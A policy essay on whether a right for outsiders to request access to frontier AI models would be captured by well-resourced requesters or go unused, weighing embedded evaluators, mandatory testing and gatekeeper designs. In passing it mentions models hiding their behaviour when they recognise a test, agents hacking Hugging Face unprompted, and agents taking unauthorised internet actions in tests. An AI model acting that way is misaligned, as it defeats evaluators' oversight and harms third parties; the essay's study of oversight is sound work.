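Suppose a law let outsiders apply to examine frontier models, much as the DSA lets researchers apply for platforms' data. Experience with other request-based rights suggests that well-resourced requesters might capture the access, or that hardly anyone might use it. Each prediction depends on several premises, and not all of them apply to models as they do to documents.

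### The capture argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Asking is costly.
2. Those who can afford to ask have interests other than the public's.
3. Places, or the staff time to deal with requests, are scarce.
4. Eligibility rules do not screen these requesters out.

If all four are true, well-resourced requesters will displace or steer the scrutiny that the right was meant to allow.

Requesting and testing a model would certainly be expensive. Applicants would probably need legal and security paperwork like the DSA's, and thorough testing means running the model many times. Evaluators often get this computing power free. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile newsletter article by Gyges (2026), estimates that METR could resell its tokens for many millions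 of dollars. A university group without a friendly developer would have to raise its own money for computing.

The second premise is weaker for models than for government records. Most companies want to use a model, not examine it, and they can buy a subscription for that. A bank would gain little from reading a developer's training records, but rival developers and some investors would gain a lot. A fund that knew how an unreleased model had performed in tests could trade on the results before they became public, as some firms try to do with records from the SEC.

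Scarcity is a bigger problem for access to models than for access to records. An agency that has released a record once can send out a second copy for almost nothing, but a developer has to supply computing power for every test, and people to supervise it and answer questions. Staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, were due to start six weeks of work inside OpenAI in early December 2026, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each person in advance and provides the devices, the workspace and the computing power. It could not do that for hundreds of teams at once. Ordinary queries over the internet are much easier to supply in bulk.

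Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rules for access. FOIA accepts anyone, while the DSA excludes applicants with commercial interests. A similar exclusion for models would keep out the resellers, law firms and data brokers that fill American request logs, so the FOIA pattern is unlikely to repeat. But the exclusion would only screen who applies, and three kinds of applicant could pass it and still distort the scrutiny.

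### Universities, dependent evaluators and rivals

A few rich universities could take most of the places. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer has 20 places and allocates them by lottery among eligible applications. Five rich universities send 12 applications each, and 40 smaller institutions send one each. The five get 12 of the 20 places on average. If each institution may send at most two applications, the five get four places on average and the smaller institutions get 16.

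This matters more if the five would ask different questions from the forty. If they would ask the same ones, the main problem is unfairness. The five may also do better work, in which case the limit has a drawback. But they could all depend on the industry, because companies now have far more resources for AI research than public institutions do, as *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* points out. A professor who needs a developer's money or computing power for other projects has a reason to pick an uncontroversial subject.

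Professional evaluators may depend on a company even more directly. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges argues that METR fails this test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges also points to the free tokens, a $10 million grant whose money came originally from a charity funded mainly by Anthropic investors, and Anthropic's ability to end METR's access at any time.

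These ties give Anthropic an opportunity to influence METR, but METR's conduct is some evidence that Anthropic has not done so. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed whether its models were automating AI research to a dangerous degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably would not have published that second judgement if it were anxious to please Anthropic.

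There is much better evidence that companies steer what evaluators can look at. In November 2026 OpenAI let in teams from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

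Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it outside scrutiny.

The terms offer some protection. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Readers will therefore see some of OpenAI's steering, but not which evaluators it decided not to invite or whether those evaluators would have asked harder questions.

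The third risk is that rival developers use outside access to learn technical secrets. A rival could not apply openly, but it could fund a university group that applies, or hire an evaluator who has just spent four months in a competitor's offices. Some organisations also work for several developers at once, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies already try to limit this risk. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

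A rival who learned a secret this way would not necessarily take anyone else's place. The harm to scrutiny would come mostly from companies' precautions against such leaks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its confidential information could help competitors speed up their own work. That is a legitimate reason, and it would apply just as strongly to a professor's findings. But a company could also use it to justify removing almost anything technical, and the public cannot judge whether each removal was necessary.

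### The non-use argument

The opposite prediction has four premises too:

1. Few people can do the work.
2. Applying costs more than it is likely to return.
3. Public interfaces, and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), are good enough substitutes.
4. Few requests mean little scrutiny.

Few people can examine how a company trains and monitors a frontier model. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and six of them are now working inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo is sending another six people to OpenAI for four months. At six people per project, the existing organisations would run out of staff long before they covered every developer.

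This shortage may not last. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that is at least $400 million a year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year with all expenses (an invented figure), that would pay for 800 evaluators, more than twenty times METR's staff. Much of the money to reduce non-use would therefore come from Anthropic, a company under evaluation.

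Many questions also don't require these skills. A psychologist studying the effects of long chatbot conversations on lonely people needs usage data and some training in statistics, not a model's activations. Thousands of people can do that work, so the first premise is true of research on how companies build models but mostly false of research on how models affect their users.

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. If an application takes *c* hours of work, succeeds with probability *q*, and leads to results worth *V* hours, it is worth making only when

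*q* × *V* > *c*

If an application took 200 hours of paperwork and had a one in four chance of success, the results would have to be worth more than 800 hours to justify applying. Under the DSA, the amount of paperwork, *c*, is large, and nobody yet knows the chance of success, *q*, since regulators do not seem to have approved any applications for non-public data. It is not surprising that researchers have filed a small fraction of the applications they had planned.

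Delay reduces *V* faster for models than for most other things. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. If an outsider had applied that day to examine the same model, and the regulator had taken the 80 working days the DSA allows, the decision would have come in late September. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1. A law could deal with this by letting the regulator approve a researcher to study a developer's current models instead of one named model, but the researcher's security paperwork would have to cover models that did not exist when they applied.

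Both arguments involve barriers to applying, such as high fees or demanding forms. The same barrier could lead to capture if rich applicants want access, or to non-use if hardly anyone does.

The access customers already have is enough for a lot of research, and open-weight models let people study internal workings without asking anybody. Someone who wants to know why language models in general make up facts has little need for a right to inspect Anthropic's models. But these substitutes are much worse for judging a particular company's most capable model. METR tested Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that METR could not use them to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

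Researchers also cannot use an open-weight model to check whether a different company's monitoring works or whether its risk report is accurate. So substitutes mostly satisfy researchers with scientific questions, and those who want to hold a company to account would still need access. A right of access is mainly for this second group, which is far smaller.

### How much a few studies can do

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A few good studies can matter more than hundreds of requests, as the Tamiflu reports did in medicine. Something similar has begun to happen with AI companies.

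METR's study of Anthropic reached a wide public. ABC News ran a wire story, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), on its main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before. NPR reported that the study had raised concern in the field and that some people had called for new regulation. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first phase of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks (Deutscher, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, 2026). By then, several safety incidents and a public resignation had also put pressure on the company, so the delay can't be attributed to the study alone.

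Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions about it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the public report to change along the lines described in the updated review. Again, it is hard to know how much of the expected change came from METR's questions.

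All of these studies came from evaluators whom a company had invited. They are good evidence that a few studies can matter, but they don't show that a right to apply would produce such studies. They may suggest that the important studies would happen without that right.

The best reason to think a right would add something is deterrence. A company that knows an outsider may check its statements has a reason to make them accurate, even if hardly anyone applies. Suppose a developer makes 100 statements about its safety practices and outsiders check five at random each year. If ten of the statements are false, the outsiders have a 42% chance of picking at least one in a given year. If only one is false, they have a 5% chance. So a few checks can discourage general carelessness, but they would hardly deter a company hiding one serious problem.

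The deterrent also disappears if the company chooses the five. A developer that agrees the scope in advance knows which statements won't be checked, and one that can refuse an applicant can avoid the check. The possibility of a request can change a company's behavior only if someone else decides on it. Even then, the company might respond by writing less down, which outsiders would find hard to notice.

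### Where the comparison with records fails

A record stays the same however many people read it, but a model may give different answers to the same question and can behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. The company may also replace the model halfway through a study. Two requesters who get the same file can check each other's reading of it, but two teams who test the same model a month apart may in effect be testing different systems.

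Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models that recognise a test may hide how they would behave outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being told to. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

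A right to request access only to the model would miss a lot. A useful right would have to cover training records, monitoring logs and perhaps interviews with staff. That would be closer to an inspector's power than to a right to request documents, and harder to grant to anyone who applies.

Under FOIA, an agency can normally give everybody any record it gives to one person, and publication is the best remedy against resellers who profit from exclusive records. Access to a frontier model can be dangerous, as when agents in the UK institute's tests took unauthorised actions on the internet, and access that is safe for one evaluator would often be harmful if given to the general public. A gatekeeper must therefore choose a small number of evaluators, so access stays scarce permanently and the public has to take part of the evaluators' findings on trust.

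Low use is also less worrying if other people are doing the checking. Few bank customers ever examine their bank's accounts, but government supervisors do. If appointed evaluators did the same for AI companies, five applications a year from outsiders might be enough. Non-use would be a serious failure only if nobody else were checking, or if the appointed evaluators had missed something.

### Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators

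In 2026, several proposals aimed to appoint such people. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the framework Anthropic published with his essay, developers would have six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder.

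The framework is also meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. Suppose five evaluators would pass the same risky model with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% (invented figures). A company that knows this and chooses its own evaluator has a 60% chance of passing. If somebody else assigns the evaluator at random, the chance falls to 32%. Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, and the ratings could also gradually remove the most lenient one.

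OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk or who would assess it. The Institute concluded that most of what the system needed did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to create much of it. This is also the first premise of the non-use argument, but under a legal duty to test, a shortage of evaluators would lead to delays or perfunctory tests rather than an absence of requests.

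In September, Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to let them in permanently and to let them publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Amodei thinks a good practice at one company pushes others to adopt it. That happened here, but in a weaker form. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time.

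At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. According to Deutscher, a federal agency or a government-licensed third party would do the auditing. Auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal a model's weights. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. No such law exists yet. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass one, but the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

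| | Request-based access | Mandatory outside testing | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An outsider who applies | The law, at set moments | The company, unless a law requires it |
| Who chooses the question | The applicant | Mostly lawmakers or the regulator | The evaluator, within an agreed scope |
| What they can see | What the gatekeeper approves | The model, and whatever the law lists | Potentially training, internal use and staff |
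| If nobody volunteers | No scrutiny | Testing is still due | Depends on the company or the law |
| Likeliest failure | Non-use | Too few testers, or lenient ones | Dependence on the company |

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR. This objection is the strongest part of Gyges's criticism because it doesn't depend on anybody's friendships. A law requiring embedded evaluators would largely answer it, provided the company could not choose them or end their access. Amodei's November outline would require them by law, so he and Gyges disagree mainly about whether a voluntary version deserves much trust in the meantime.

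Requests would still be useful even with a good system of appointed evaluators. Amodei's mandatory tests concern catastrophic risks, so a researcher studying how chatbots affect teenagers or news publishers would get little from them. Outsiders could also use requests to check the evaluators, for example by repeating an analysis whose evidence the company had redacted. Transluce writes of its own work that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

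Mandatory testing could also repeat the FOIA pattern of heavy commercial use. If a federal agency audited AI developers, its reports would be agency records, and anyone could request them. Resellers already request the FDA's factory inspection reports, and rival developers and investors would surely be among the first to request reports on AI companies. The agency could withhold trade secrets, but its staff would have to review every report line by line to find them. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring the agency to publish a redacted version of each report when the report is finished.

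### Three ways to run a right of access

The choice of gatekeeper has a large effect on which prediction comes true. Imagine a developer that can host 30 outside projects a year, and 300 researchers who have both the skill and a question. A third of them want to study something that the company would prefer to leave alone. Three designs might work out as follows:

| Invented figures | Chosen by the company | Vetted by a regulator | Vetted and funded by an independent body |
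|---|---|---|---|
| What applicants must do | Fill in a short form | Prove that they meet legal conditions | Submit a plan; the body pays for the rest |
| Applications | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| Projects | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Empty places | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Projects on unwelcome questions | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If the company chooses who gets access, the access is unlikely to go unused. Short application forms attract many people, and thousands apply each month for Anthropic's research credits. The problem is that the company can steer access away from questions it doesn't welcome. If 30 projects were picked at random, about ten would be on such questions, but the table assumes that the company admits only two. It can do this without refusing anyone for an improper reason, because it has 200 applications to choose from and every project it admits may be excellent. Publishing the subjects of rejected applications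 would make the pattern visible.

This design would still allow more scrutiny than the regulator's if the company admitted five unwelcome projects. Some companies might do so because their staff want to find their own mistakes or because openness helps them recruit. But nothing would stop them from changing their minds after the first embarrassing result.

With a regulator in charge, the company cannot turn down critics, so a third of the approved projects are on questions it doesn't welcome. The 12 projects the regulator approves produce twice as much unwelcome scrutiny as the 30 the company approves when it is in charge. This is also the cheapest design that offers real deterrence, because the developer doesn't know who will apply or what they will ask. But 18 places stay empty because the paperwork puts most researchers off applying. Those who do apply would tend to come from institutions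 with lawyers and secure servers. They would take a large share of the projects, but that isn't capture, because with places to spare they displace no one. The remedy is simpler paperwork or help with it, rather than quotas.

An independent body that pays for the preparation, the computing power and a secure place to work removes most of the cost. Applications rise to 120, every place fills, and 90 applicants are turned away. Experienced applicants with polished plans could then displace newcomers, which they could not do while places stood empty. Making it easier to apply therefore weakens the argument that access would go unused and strengthens the argument that it would be captured, unless the number of places grows too. The body would need rules that the regulator could do without, such as a limit on applications per institution, or a lottery among all the plans that are good enough.

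The body could be captured as well. The people best able to judge applications will often have worked for a developer or hope to, and one committee choosing all 30 projects could overlook the same subjects every year. If developers funded the body voluntarily, they could stop giving after an unwelcome study, which would leave it in much the same position as an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. A compulsory levy would avoid this, as long as the law fixed the amount and the developers had no say in how the body spent the money.

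The levy need not be large. If each project cost $500,000, a figure made up for illustration, 30 projects a year would cost $15 million, under 4% of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest annually in evaluation. It would be harder to persuade developers to host researchers they did not choose and to give them more than ordinary customers get. A developer could obey the law and still reply slowly, let researchers talk only to approved staff, and heavily redact records, so the body would also need a way to challenge each refusal before a regulator or a court.
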